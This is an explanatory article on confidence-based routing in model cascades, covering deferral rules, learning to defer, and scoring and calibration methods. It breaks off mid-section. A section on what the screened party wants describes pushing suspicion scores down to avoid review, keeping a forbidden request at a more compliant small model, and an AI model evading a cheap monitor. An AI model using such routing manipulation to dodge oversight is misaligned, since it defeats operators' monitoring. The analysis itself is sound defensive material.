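# Confidence-based routing in model cascades and how it can be manipulated

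## What a model cascade is and what its routing decides

A model cascade is a sequence of models, usually ordered from cheapest to most expensive, in which each later model runs only if a rule applied to the previous model's output sends the case on. The models may be large language models that answer questions or classifiers that sort inputs into categories such as harmless and harmful, and the last step may be a person. Operators build cascades because a small model can handle much of their traffic about as well as a large one, for far less money. To identify the cases the small model handles badly, most cascades use a single number attached to its output. Anyone who can influence that number can influence which model or person handles the case.

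The first stage of a model cascade is a cheap model or classifier that receives every case. The second stage is a more expensive model, classifier or person that receives only some of them. Escalating a case (many papers write "deferring") means sending it to the second stage, and the deferral rule determines which cases are sent.

### One question to a support chatbot

Customer service is a typical use. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the paper that brought cascades to commercial language models, estimates what a small business would pay to answer every customer question with OpenAI's GPT-4. The business's 15,000 customers send 360,000 questions a month, each with a prompt of about 1,800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and an answer of about 80 tokens. At early 2023 prices, this costs roughly $21,200 a month.

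Suppose the business now puts a small model in front of the large one. A customer writes that her lamp arrived with a cracked shade five weeks ago and asks whether she can still return it. The small model drafts an answer saying no, because returns close after thirty days. A scoring program takes the question and the draft and computes a confidence score between 0 and 1, which the system treats as the chance that the draft is right. The draft scores 0.55. This is below the business's threshold of 0.8, the score a draft needs to be sent, so the system drops the draft and passes the question to the large model, which finds the exception for damaged goods. The customer sees only the large model's answer. If she had asked about opening hours, the draft might have scored 0.97 and been sent to her without the large model running.

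The score is an estimate, because nothing in the cascade compares the draft with the correct answer. In FrugalGPT, the score comes from DistilBERT, a separate small language model that Chen and colleagues trained to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer is correct. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes other sources for the score. Some designers ask the first model to rate its own answer. For programming questions, one group has the model write tests along with its code and counts how many tests the code passes.

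The saving is easy to compute. Let the first stage cost 1 unit per case and the second 20, and let the escalation rate, the share of all cases sent to the second stage, be 15%. Every case pays for the first stage and 15 in 100 pay for the second as well:

average cost = 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4

Sending every case to the large model would cost 20 per case. An escalated case costs 21 because both models run, and the customer waits for both. Each further percentage point of escalation adds 0.2 units, which is 5% of the average bill. At an escalation rate of 50% the average is 11, and at 95% it is 20, so the cascade saves nothing. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), a paper on a rival method in which the large model supplies only a hint, calls cascades ill-suited to strict budgets because small models often fail on complex tasks and each failure triggers a full run of the large model.

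### Doubt, suspicion and choosing in advance

The chatbot is a quality cascade, which escalates when the first model has low confidence in its answer. A screening cascade escalates when the first stage flags a case as suspicious, and clears the rest. For example, a messaging service might run a small classifier on every message to estimate the chance that it is a scam, send high-scoring messages to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer, and deliver the rest without further review. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers for harmful requests are also screening cascades.

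Quality cascades and screening cascades look alike on a diagram, but they can treat the same message differently. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier's confidence as the highest probability it gives to any category. With only two categories, scam and harmless, the classifier is 97% confident whether it gives a message a scam probability of 0.97 or 0.03. A quality cascade would stop at the first stage in both cases, blocking the message at 0.97 and delivering the one at 0.03. A screening cascade with a threshold of 0.5 would escalate the message at 0.97 and clear the one at 0.03. It would also clear a message at 0.45, which a quality cascade would escalate because the classifier is very unsure about it.

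So a manipulation that lowers the first stage's score has opposite effects in the two designs. If the score measures confidence, the result is forced escalation, in which a case that would have stopped at the first stage goes to the second. If the score measures suspicion, the result is suppressed escalation, in which a case that should have gone to the second stage stops at the first.

| | Quality cascade | Screening cascade |
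|---|---|---|
| The score estimates | the chance that the first answer is right | the chance that the case is harmful |
| Escalation follows | a low score | a high score |
| Pushing the score down causes | forced escalation | suppressed escalation |
| Pushing the score up causes | suppressed escalation | forced escalation |

Unlike both, a router picks a model from the input alone, before any model has answered. This avoids generating drafts that the system throws away, but gives the router less information to go on. A router might well give the question about the lamp to the small model, because the question is short and plain and the trouble shows only in the draft. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026), a router can choose from a broad pool of models but cannot revise its choice once the answer exists, while a conventional cascade can reconsider an answer but cannot freely choose which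 model comes next. Moslem and Kelleher describe a hybrid method that chooses the best next model after each answer and can skip or reorder the models.

To mislead a router, an attacker has to make the input look easy or hard. In a cascade, the deferral rule also depends on the first model's answer. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) argues that the rest of the cascade can neutralise an attack aimed only at the answering model or only at the scoring component.

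### From the reject option to GPT-5

The statistical idea behind confidence-based routing comes from machines that read print. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated the recognition of worn or smudged characters as a problem in decision theory. The designer either assigns a weight to each consequence of the system's decisions and minimises the expected loss, or limits how often the system may reject a character and minimises errors under that limit. Jitkrittum and colleagues state the modern problem in nearly the same form, but with a cap on the escalation rate instead of the rejection rate. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. A set of university lecture slides, *Classification Reliability and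 Reject Option*, lists two places to send a rejected character, another system or a human supervisor, and cascades use both today.

Face detection was the main influence on screening cascades. The detector that Viola and Jones (2001) describe in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* examines tens of thousands of small windows in every image, of which at most a few dozen contain a face. Its first classifier uses only two features, which compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and takes about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones lowered its threshold until it kept every face in a validation set, although it then also kept 40% of the windows without one. Each classifier passes the windows it keeps to the next, slightly more complex classifier and rejects the rest immediately. The full detector has 38 stages, but *Fast and Robust Classification using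 Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* reports that the average window goes through fewer than two.

Viola and Jones call the rate of missed faces the key measure of such a filter. Later stages can correct a false alarm, but they never receive a face that an earlier stage rejected, so a face must pass every stage to be detected. If each of 38 stages kept 99% of the faces that reached it, only about 68% (0.99³⁸) would pass them all. To keep 90% overall, each stage must keep about 99.7%.

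In FrugalGPT, the first stage writes answers instead of sorting images. The main worked example uses financial headlines to classify the price of gold as going up, going down or staying level, or to mark that the headline doesn't mention its direction. Given a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimiser selected three models. GPT-J, a small model, answers first, and its answer is accepted if it scores above 0.96. Otherwise J1-L, another small model, answers, with a threshold of only 0.37, and GPT-4 handles the remaining questions. This cut the cost by 80% and raised accuracy by 1.5% compared with GPT-4 alone. The 98% saving that later papers often repeat is the largest that Chen and colleagues found while matching the best single model. These conditions are favourable, with a narrow task, test questions from the same dataset as the training questions, and nobody trying to influence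 the score.

The best-known recent deployed system is a router. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a real-time router that picks between them by conversation type, complexity, need for tools and explicit intent. Writing "think hard about this" makes the router more likely to pick the reasoning model. Users also influence its later choices, because OpenAI continuously trains it on, among other things, which responses people prefer and when they switch models by hand. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that, according to a release note of 11 December 2025, OpenAI had removed automatic switching to its reasoning model for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan, so their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default.

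### Two routing errors and who pays for them

A deferral rule can fail in two ways. A needless escalation sends a case to the second stage when the improvement is too small to justify the cost. A missed escalation stops a case that the second stage would have handled better. A wrong first answer is not enough to justify escalation, because the second model may be wrong too. The optimal rule therefore weighs the expected gain in accuracy against the cost of the second stage. Escalation can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model was right on about 6% of the gold headlines.

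In a quality cascade, the operator pays for each needless escalation, 20 units in the example above, and the customer waits a little longer. When an escalation is missed, the customer gets a worse answer and usually can't tell that a better one was available. This can cause resentment. After GPT-5 launched, Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained about degraded performance and that many people blamed the router. It is impossible to tell from such complaints how much was due to the router's mistakes, because the new models brought other changes and users were also upset that OpenAI had withdrawn older models.

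In screening, routing errors affect more people. A needless escalation takes up reviewers' time and burdens an innocent sender, whose message is delayed or whose private words are read by a stranger. The worst consequences of a missed escalation often fall on someone outside the exchange, such as the person who receives the scam. A designer may therefore copy Viola and Jones and tolerate a great many false alarms at the first stage. This is reasonable when the second stage is a slightly slower classifier, but with human reviewers the workload soon becomes heavy. If harmful messages are rare, a first stage that sends 40% of the harmless ones to reviewers gives them close to 40% of all traffic to read.

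Needless escalations are also easier for the operator to find than missed ones. The operator can identify a needless escalation by comparing the two stages' outputs, but has no second output to compare when the cascade wrongly stops at the first stage. An operator who tunes a cascade from its logs will therefore notice wasted money sooner than lost quality, unless they also send a random sample of the stopped cases to the second stage.

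### What the screened party wants

The errors described so far are accidental. But the person, organisation or model whose input or output the cascade judges, called the screened party here, often has a stake in where the case is sent.

The mildest motive for manipulating routing is to get a better answer. A customer on a cheap plan may want the large model for an ordinary question, and can get it by forcing escalation. Moslem and Kelleher list this among the risks of routing because the operator ends up paying for quality it did not intend to provide. This kind of manipulation is close to ordinary use, since a user who asks GPT-5 to think hard is also trying to influence the routing, using a method that OpenAI has published.

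Others want a favourable decision. An insurer might have a cheap model settle the claims it is sure about and pass the doubtful ones to an adjuster. A claimant who expects the adjuster to be strict gains if the model confidently approves the claim, while one who expects the adjuster to be generous gains if the model is unsure and passes the claim on. Whether a claimant should try to raise or lower the model's confidence therefore depends on how the model and the adjuster differ, which an outsider may learn only by submitting several claims.

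Fraudsters, spammers and users seeking forbidden information want to avoid review. In a screening cascade, the easiest way for them to do this is to get a suspicion score too low to trigger escalation. An AI model can be in the same position when a monitor that is cheap to run reads its output and forwards the suspicious parts to a stronger monitor or a person.

Sun and colleagues add attackers who care little about any single answer. One might trigger the expensive model repeatedly to slow the service for everyone else, as in a denial-of-service attack on a website. Another might cause systematic errors to make users lose trust in the system. They also describe a motive that spans the two types of cascade. A person with a forbidden request may want a quality cascade to stop at its first stage, because the small model is easier to talk into complying than the large one, which would have refused.

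## When a case should go to the second stage

Even when no one is trying to influence the score, an operator has to decide which cases are worth sending to the second stage. Most quality cascades send the cases where the first model has the lowest confidence, which is the best choice only under certain conditions.

### The optimal rule

Jitkrittum and colleagues treat escalation as having a price and add it to the errors. For a cascade of two classifiers, the deferral rule should minimise

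total cost = share of cases stopped with a wrong first answer + share of cases escalated to a wrong second answer + c × escalation rate

Here c is the weight of one escalation relative to one wrong answer. At c = 0.05, twenty escalations count as much as one wrong answer. An operator with a fixed budget can cap the escalation rate instead. Under mild conditions, each cap gives the same rule as some value of c.

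To derive the best rule, take a single case x. Let p₁(x) be the chance that the first model gets it right and p₂(x) the chance that the second model does. Stopping has an expected cost of 1 − p₁(x), the chance of a wrong first answer. Escalating has an expected cost of 1 − p₂(x) + c. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

1 − p₂(x) + c < 1 − p₁(x), or equivalently p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c

The total cost is an average over cases, and the rule can treat each case separately, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost in each case also minimises the total. The optimal rule escalates a case when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than c. A wrong decision raises the case's expected cost by the distance between that gap and c, so a mistake adds little near the cut-off and a lot when one model is far better.

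Suppose a support chatbot receives three questions and c is 0.05. One customer wants to return a damaged rug. Another asks whether a sold-out rug will be back in stock by Christmas, a question on which both models can only guess yes or no. A third asks whether a discount code covers delivery.

| Question | First model right | Second model right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged rug | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
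| Sold-out rug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Discount code | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

If the business can escalate only two of the three questions, a rule based on low confidence escalates the damaged rug and the sold-out rug. The expected number of correct answers is then 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.85 = 2.30. The optimal rule escalates the damaged rug and the discount code, for 0.95 + 0.50 + 0.99 = 2.44. If the business can escalate only one question, the low-confidence rule escalates the sold-out rug and gains nothing. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that escalates the discount question at 0.85 also escalates the sold-out rug at 0.50. Escalating all three questions also gives 2.44, but uses one more escalation than the optimal rule.

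### When the first model's confidence is enough

The optimal rule is hard to apply directly because the operator would have to know how well the second model will do before running it. Lemma 4.1 in the paper by Jitkrittum and colleagues gives a condition under which the operator doesn't need to know this. If ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by that chance minus the second model's, then escalating the cases where the first model is least confident is optimal at every escalation rate.

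This is because a threshold only splits an ordered list in two. If two scores put the cases in the same order, using either one selects the same cases for any given number of escalations, even if their values are quite different. In the example, the condition fails because the sold-out rug is first in line for escalation when cases are ranked by confidence but last when they are ranked by the gap.

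The condition holds if the second model is equally likely to be right on every case. If it had a 95% chance of being right on all three questions, the gaps would be 0.35, 0.45 and 0.10, and the sold-out rug would rightly go first. Chow's rule for rejecting unreadable characters corresponds to a second stage that is always right. The condition also holds if both models are less accurate on the same cases, as long as the second model's accuracy falls more slowly. This plausibly describes a small and a large general-purpose model, and it helps explain why confidence often works well in practice. In an experiment with two image classifiers that both covered all of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Jitkrittum and colleagues found that using the second model's confidence as well added little.

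The lemma concerns the true chance that the first model is right. A computed confidence score may estimate this chance poorly, which is a separate source of error.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which even an accurate confidence score can be the wrong basis for escalation:

One experiment tested confidence-based escalation with a second model that specialized in dogs. The first model, MobileNet V2, was a small classifier trained on all of ImageNet. The second, EfficientNet B0, was a larger classifier trained on every image in the 119 dog categories but only a fraction of the other images. When that fraction was 4% or 2%, confidence-based escalation did clearly worse than a rule that compared the two models' confidence, because it kept sending hard images of other things to a model that was good only at dogs. Comparing the two models' confidence isn't a complete solution,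 because a version of the second model trained only on dogs was often highly confident about images that contained no dog.

**Noisy labels.** If the recorded answers for some cases are partly random, no model can predict them well. The first model has low confidence on these cases, so the cascade escalates them, but the second model does no better. One experiment tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, by giving random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of them. Confidence-based escalation wasted much of its budget on the affected images. It also did poorly on a version of Mini-ImageNet, a smaller image collection, in which 60% of the labels were noisy. The sold-out rug is a similar case, since neither model has the information needed to answer.

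A cascade may face distribution shift, meaning a different mix of cases in use than in training. In one experiment, researchers trained two classifiers on a version of CIFAR-100 in which common categories had 500 images each and rare ones only 50, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger model did better on the rare categories, so images from those categories were most worth escalating. The first model's confidence didn't identify them reliably, and its disadvantage grew as more categories became rare.

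### How often the second model helps

In all three situations, the second model's advantage varies from case to case, and recent work on language models suggests that this is normal. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) scores an escalation as +1 (a rescue) if the second model corrects a wrong first answer, −1 (a harm) if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 if both models are right or both are wrong. Escalations that score 0 waste money. A better estimate of the first model's uncertainty doesn't remove this waste, because it adds no information about what the second model can do.

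*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two judges, models that decide which of two answers is better, on a test set called JudgeBench. The cheap judge, JEV, makes 75 errors, and the large one, OpenAI's GPT-6, makes 24. Escalating every case to GPT-6 would correct 60 of JEV's errors but introduce 9 new ones, a net gain of 51 correct answers. Even a perfect detector of JEV's errors would waste a fifth of its escalations (15 of 75) on cases that GPT-6 also gets wrong.

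With a weak second model, the waste can be much larger. In a run of 100 questions in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), the large model was right only 36% of the time. The small model's uncertainty was about the same on questions the large model could answer and those it couldn't, so it was little better than chance at picking out the questions worth escalating. Operators should care about this result because they pay for the large model's run whether or not its answer is right. The paper concludes that the test is unfair to a signal computed from the small model alone, which is reasonable as a point about the signal, since it may still be good at detecting the small model's errors.

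A cascade can be more accurate than its second stage only by keeping first-stage answers that are right where the second stage would have been wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found few such answers among models that grade written work. On each of its test sets with graded scores, the best cascade kept at most 14 of them. When these answers are so rare, the main benefit of a cascade is that it costs less for about the same accuracy.

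Cascades can still do better than the best single model an operator could afford. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks, using nine different scores. Two-model cascades raised mean accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over choosing one model. Bouchard also simulated scores that separated the current model's right answers from its wrong ones well and reflected nothing else. With these scores, allowing more than two models raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks.

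### Training a rule to predict the gain

If confidence is the wrong quantity, an operator can train a separate deferral model to predict the gap between the two classifiers' chances of being right. Jitkrittum and colleagues run both classifiers once on a held-out set of labelled images, 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They score each image +1 if only the second classifier is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise. A small neural network learns to predict this score from the first classifier's output, including its ten highest probabilities and the category it chose. In use, the cascade runs the second classifier only when the predicted score exceeds the threshold c.

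The category chosen by the first classifier is useful because it indicates what the image likely shows. With the dog specialist, the deferral model can learn to escalate when the first classifier picks a breed of dog, and the gain was largest at low escalation rates. With noisy labels, it can learn not to escalate images with extremely low confidence. In both settings, the deferral model beat confidence-based routing over much of the range of escalation rates. It also did better when many categories were rare in training.

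The method needs labelled cases that both models have answered, and it can fail even with them. When the team trained the specialist on 8% of the non-dog images, the specialist's advantage became harder to predict. The deferral model then fitted its training set but failed on new images, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. If the second model's errors follow no pattern visible in the first model's output, the best prediction of those errors is a constant, and the rule reduces to ordinary confidence-based routing.

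Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, add direct information about the second model to the routing decision. In their cascade, the first model is a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 and the second is a 70-billion-parameter version. They run the second model once on a training set and use the results to train an 86-million-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, how reliable the second model's answer will be. A deferral model combines this prediction with measurements from several layers of the first model. It is trained to predict whether the first model is wrong and the second is right.

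They tested the cascade on multiple-choice questions and compared it with a threshold on the small model's highest answer probability. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the cascade matched the ordinary threshold's accuracy while escalating 12.5% of questions instead of 20%, which reduced total computation by 19.5%. On the harder set of ARC science questions, it needed to escalate only 8.6%, which reduced computation by 29.4%. On CommonsenseQA, where both models performed poorly, the reduction was 5.8%.

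The largest saving, 42.5%, came from a comparison at a 40% escalation rate on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This is weak evidence that predicting the large model's confidence helps, because a version that used only the small model's internal measurements did slightly better over the full range of escalation rates on BoolQ. On MMLU, adding the prediction did improve the cascade, and using the large model's actual confidence improved it further. The method therefore seems most useful when differences between questions show which ones the large model can answer.

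### Training the first model together with the rule

The methods above leave the first model unchanged. Learning to defer trains the first model and the deferral rule together, so that the first model can concentrate on cases the second stage handles badly. The second stage, usually called the expert in this literature, is often a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) illustrates the benefit with an example in which the data comes from two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can only draw a straight line. If the classifier trains on all the data, it may fit neither group. It should fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

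Their objective charges the system for the classifier's error when the classifier decides and for the expert's error when the expert does. This is hard to optimise directly, so they add "defer" to the classifier's categories as one more possible output and train with the loss

loss = −log p(true category) − e × log p(defer)

where e is 1 if the expert got the training example right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the classifier reduces its loss only by learning the true category. When the expert was right, it can also reduce its loss by deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss over all possible functions gives the optimal rule for free escalation, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

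They compared joint training with training one model to classify and another to predict whether the expert is right, then deferring to the expert when the second model is more confident than the first. In 200 trials on simulated data like the two-group example, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average, but only when they stopped training the model to classify examples that the expert had right. Otherwise it roughly matched the separate models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, they simulated experts who were perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest, and joint training was about 1 point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who was perfect on five categories, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the separate models.

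An experiment with labels from crowdworkers shows why the escalation penalty c matters. The simulated expert copied the answers of an average worker and was right about 95.2% of the time. Joint training gave a combined accuracy of 96.3% and sent 48% of the images to the expert, while the separate models gave 95.1% and sent 21%. The 1.2-point gain required about 28 more escalations per 100 images, which is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.043. At the value of 0.05 used for the chatbot, the separate models would be the better choice. Mozannar and Sontag's objective can include a penalty for each use of the expert, but this experiment had none.

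### Choosing among several experts

The optimal rule extends easily to more than one expert. The system should choose the option with the lowest sum of error probability and price, counting the first model's own answer as an option. Training is harder. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that adding a "defer" output for each expert distorts Mozannar and Sontag's loss. Every expert who is right adds a term, so an example that six of eight experts get right has seven times its normal weight in training. Examples that many experts get right tend to be easy, and their extra weight draws training away from the close decisions between answering and deferring.

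One existing correction rewards only one correct expert for each example. Training then lowers the scores of the other correct experts, which can eliminate a rarely needed specialist. In a simulation, the corrected method never chose the specialist when the specialist and a rival were both right. Montreuil and colleagues give each expert a separate output that estimates only whether that expert is right, and their method chose the specialist in 99.4% of those cases.

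On real tasks the improvements are modest. With 8, 16 and 32 simulated experts on CIFAR-10, the new method reached about 92% accuracy, roughly one point better than a classifier alone. One of the older methods fell from 86% to 78% as the number of experts grew. On a forest-cover dataset with five trained models as experts, the new method reached 93.4% and the classifier alone reached 92.9%. Perfect routing among those five experts would have beaten the best of them by 9.8 points, so the new method missed most of the possible gain.

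Experts may also need different information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to systems that choose an expert and decide whether to buy extra material for that expert, such as a retrieved document. The system adds the expert's fee and the price of any material to the expected loss of each combination, then picks the lowest total. An expert who is worse than the others without a document can therefore be the best choice with one, if the document helps enough to justify its price.

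All of these methods assume that nobody is trying to mislead the deferral rule, although adversarially robust versions of learning to defer also exist.

### When errors differ in harm

Counting errors treats every wrong answer as equally bad. If they differ, the rule has to compare expected harm. Let ℓ(y, a) be the harm of giving answer a when the truth is y, let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the two models' answers, and let k be the cost of one escalation in the same units. Escalation is worthwhile when

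E[ℓ(y, h₁(x)) | x] − E[ℓ(y, h₂(x)) | x] > k

Each E[… | x] is the average harm over cases that look like x. If every error costs the same amount L, this reduces to the earlier rule with c = k/L. If escalating costs one cent and an error costs 20 cents, c is 0.05. If an error costs $10, c is 0.001, and even a tiny improvement in accuracy justifies using the second model.

When errors are expensive enough, the first stage may not be worth having. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested three cascades on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with Alibaba's Qwen3 235B as the second stage. Sending every question straight to Qwen3 did better once a mistake cost more than $0.10, provided the cost of waiting for the answer was low enough. The best cascade used Llama 3.1 405B as its first stage, although that model was less accurate on its own than Llama 3.3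 70B. The paper attributes this result to the 405B model's ability to check its own answers, so the most accurate cheap model isn't always the best first stage.

Unequal harm matters most in a screening cascade, where the first stage can only clear a message or escalate it. Suppose a missed scam costs $100, blocking a harmless message costs $5, and a review costs $0.50. Suppose also that the second stage catches 90% of scams but blocks 2% of harmless messages. If a message has probability q of being a scam, clearing it has an expected cost of $100q. Escalating it costs $0.50 for the review, plus an expected $10q for scams the second stage misses and $0.10 × (1 − q) for harmless messages it blocks. Escalation is cheaper when q exceeds about 0.7%, so a message with a 1% chance of being a scam should go to the second stage, even though clearing it would be right 99 times in 100. If a missed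 scam also cost only $5, the cut-off would rise to about 13%.

These averages can hide differences between groups. Using 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When they combined the two using separately trained confidence scores, the difference rose to 0.449. With an expert who made more errors on the other tweets, it fell to 0.151. Joint training didn't reduce the disparity significantly, so an operator who cares about it has to measure it on the whole cascade.

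## Confidence scores and how far they can be trusted

The rules in the previous section use the true chance that the first model is right. A working cascade must use a computed score because the true chance is never available, and different methods can give the same answer very different scores.

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a lamp that arrived cracked five weeks ago, and the small model wrongly drafts "No, returns have closed". The scores below are invented, but real systems use the same calculations.

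### Six ways to score one answer

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token before each one. Answer-token probability is the probability of the token that states the decision. If the model gave "No" 0.82 and "Yes" 0.18, the draft scores 0.82. For a classifier, the equivalent is the highest category probability. Jitkrittum and colleagues mention an alternative, entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the categories. Both measures take almost no extra compute, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But the operator has to be able to see those probabilities, and companies that sell access to their models often withhold them, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

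Sequence likelihood uses every token in the answer. Suppose the draft's five tokens (counting the comma) had probabilities of 0.82, 0.95, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. Their product, 0.21, is the model's probability of writing exactly this sentence. Long answers get tiny products, so systems usually average over the tokens. The geometric mean here is 0.73. Some of the apparent doubt is only about wording. The token "returns" got 0.50 because the model could just as easily have written "unfortunately", which wouldn't have changed the answer.

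Another method runs the model several times, with some randomness, and measures how often the runs agree. If three of five runs say no and two say yes, the score is 0.6. This works with any model that accepts questions, but the system needs a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, which is harder for a paragraph than for yes or no. With the figures used earlier (1 unit for the first stage, 20 for the second, 15% of cases escalated), running the first stage five times instead of once also raises the average cost per case from 4 units to 8. Each run is especially expensive with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run.

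Verbal confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. On a scale from 0 to 100, the small model might write "90", which gives a score of 0.90. This takes a few extra tokens and no special access, but text in the input can influence the number. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the model reasons from confidence stated afterwards, because only the later number can reflect the reasoning.

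A related method, which *EpiCaR* (2026) uses, asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the token probabilities of the reply:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.63 and "no" 0.27, the score is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70. Dividing by the sum excludes the probability assigned to other words.

A separate scoring model, like the one in FrugalGPT, gave this draft 0.55. The operator can use such a scorer with any first model, but has to collect answers labelled right or wrong to train it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained a scorer as large as the answering model, so each answer requires running two large models.

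A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the first model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum z into a score with 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0.4 gives 0.60. Running a probe takes almost no computation, which is one reason some deployed safeguards use them. Training one requires labelled answers and access to the model's activations.

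| Signal | Score for the draft | What the operator needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.82 | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Sequence likelihood (per token) | 0.73 | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.60 | Ability to submit questions | Four more runs |
| Verbal confidence | 0.90 | Ability to submit questions | A few tokens |
| Separate scoring model | 0.55 | Labelled answers | One run of the scorer |
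| Probe | 0.60 | Labelled answers and activations | Almost none |

With a threshold of 0.8, a system using answer-token probability or verbal confidence would send the wrong answer to the customer, while one using any of the other four signals would escalate it. Systems can also combine signals. Del and colleagues average agreement and verbal confidence, which here gives (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75.

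### Calibration and ranking quality

One draft can't show which method is best, because the draft is either right or wrong and a score of 0.55 is compatible with both. A score has to be tested over many answers, and for two separate properties.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a proportion p of the answers that receive that score are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers with similar scores into bins:

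ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers a confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first bin and 0.6 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the tester chooses.

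Ranking quality is how well the score puts right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which make 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 768 pairs and ties in 960, so AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016 = 0.62.

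A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. The operator can then only escalate everything or nothing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of constant score to show why it reports both measures.

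Suppose a score equals the square of the true chance of being right. It puts answers in the same order as the true chance, so no score based on the same information can rank them better. But a threshold of 0.8 on this score corresponds to a true chance of 0.894, the square root of 0.8, so the cascade escalates an answer with an 85% chance of being right, which scores only 0.72. An operator who knows about the distortion can undo it by taking the square root, or can ignore it and escalate the lowest-scoring 15% of cases. No such adjustment works for a score that is the same for every answer, because it contains no information about which answers are wrong. Ranking quality therefore matters more for choosing which cases to escalate, and calibration matters when the operator wants to interpret a threshold as a probability or compare it with a cost.

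A third measure, the Brier score, combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. To do better, a model with the same accuracy has to give lower scores, on average, to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

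### Measured confidence in current models

Damani and colleagues summarise the early work on confidence in language models. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models judge answers "true" or "false" and used the probability of that judgement as the confidence score. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words than when researchers read it from their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was generally too high.

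Damani and colleagues also compared several signals directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The last row shows their own training method, RLCR, explained below. The other rows use a model trained only to give right answers.

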